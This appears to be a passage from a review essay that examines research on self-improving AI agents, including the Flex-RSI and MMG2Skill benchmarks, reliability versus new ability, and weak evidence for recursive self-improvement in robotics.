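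Jiang also describes Flex-RSI, a set of 24 tasks in robot simulation, questions about videos and spatial scenes, and image and video generation. Agents edit their own instructions and control code under a fixed token budget. They see labels for practice examples, but edits are kept or dropped based on results on a hidden validation set, and the test set is used only once, to score the agent after the run. The edits raised the test score in six of seven paired runs. If the edits made no difference and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the score would rise in six or more of the seven runs about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, and the controls are better than most, but seven runs is a small sample.

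Che, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MMG2Skill*, withhold the score throughout revision. Their benchmark, MMG2Skill-Bench, has 130 tasks in desktop software, Minecraft and two table games, and supplies public guides with text and pictures. The agent turns a guide into written skills, attempts the task, diagnoses its own attempt from what it could see, and edits the skills. It gets up to five attempts and stops when it judges that it has succeeded. The table gives average scores over six models:

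| Tasks | No guide | Guide pasted into the prompt | Written skills, before revision | Written skills, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 42.7 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Minecraft | 43.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 66.1 |
| Table games | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

The last column covers up to five attempts, so some of the gain from revision could come from retrying. To check this more closely, Che and colleagues also ran the agent with the original guide and its accumulated diagnoses in the prompt but without editing any skills, using the same five attempts and stopping rule. The two models they tested this way still did better with edited skills on desktop tasks and Minecraft. This is good evidence that writing the lessons into a skill helps, but it does not show how well plain retries would have done.

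One of their cases looks like new ability. When asked to make sticks from bamboo in Minecraft, agents without the guide kept looking for wood until they ran out of steps, while agents with skills from the guide used the bamboo. The new knowledge came from a human-written page, much as Yue and colleagues' distilled model got its wider range from a stronger model. The agent's own reflection then helped it apply that knowledge in the game.

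### What reliability is worth

Supporters of self-evolution can reply that users need reliability. An agent that orders ten phone cases to get one right is of little use to a shopper who wants only one. Raising pass@1 from 0.2 to 0.9 is a large practical gain even if pass@100 stays the same or falls.

On long tasks, better reliability can look like new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it now regularly finishes a task it almost never finished before. Whole-task scores alone can't distinguish this from new ability, so researchers should also test the steps separately.

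This reply does not support the claim that an agent can indefinitely extend the range of tasks it can solve through its own practice. To learn from successes, the agent must sometimes succeed. If it solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, and the other groups give GRPO no training signal. If training makes rare solutions even rarer, later rounds have fewer successes to learn from.

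Early gains are also weak evidence of how long improvement will continue. In *The Trinity* (2026), a system that refines its own modules and practice tasks raised its average on unseen benchmarks from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds, with the underlying model fixed. This is stronger evidence than a rising training score because the benchmarks were unseen, but the first round supplied 15.6 of the 22 points, and four rounds are too few to show whether the later gains would have continued. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a coding system in which an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its modified descendants would be, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44.

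The choice of tasks further limits the conclusions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that 69% of 45 self-improving systems rely on a fixed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and concludes that gains on scientific benchmarks do not prove general ability in a science. In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues write that the field's most neglected area is measurement rigorous enough for governance.

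The gap between claims and tests is widest in robotics. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists more than a dozen robot systems whose developers describe them as recursively self-improving, but finds no comparison that isolates a recursive gain. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that researchers still lack a common benchmark for comparing such methods.
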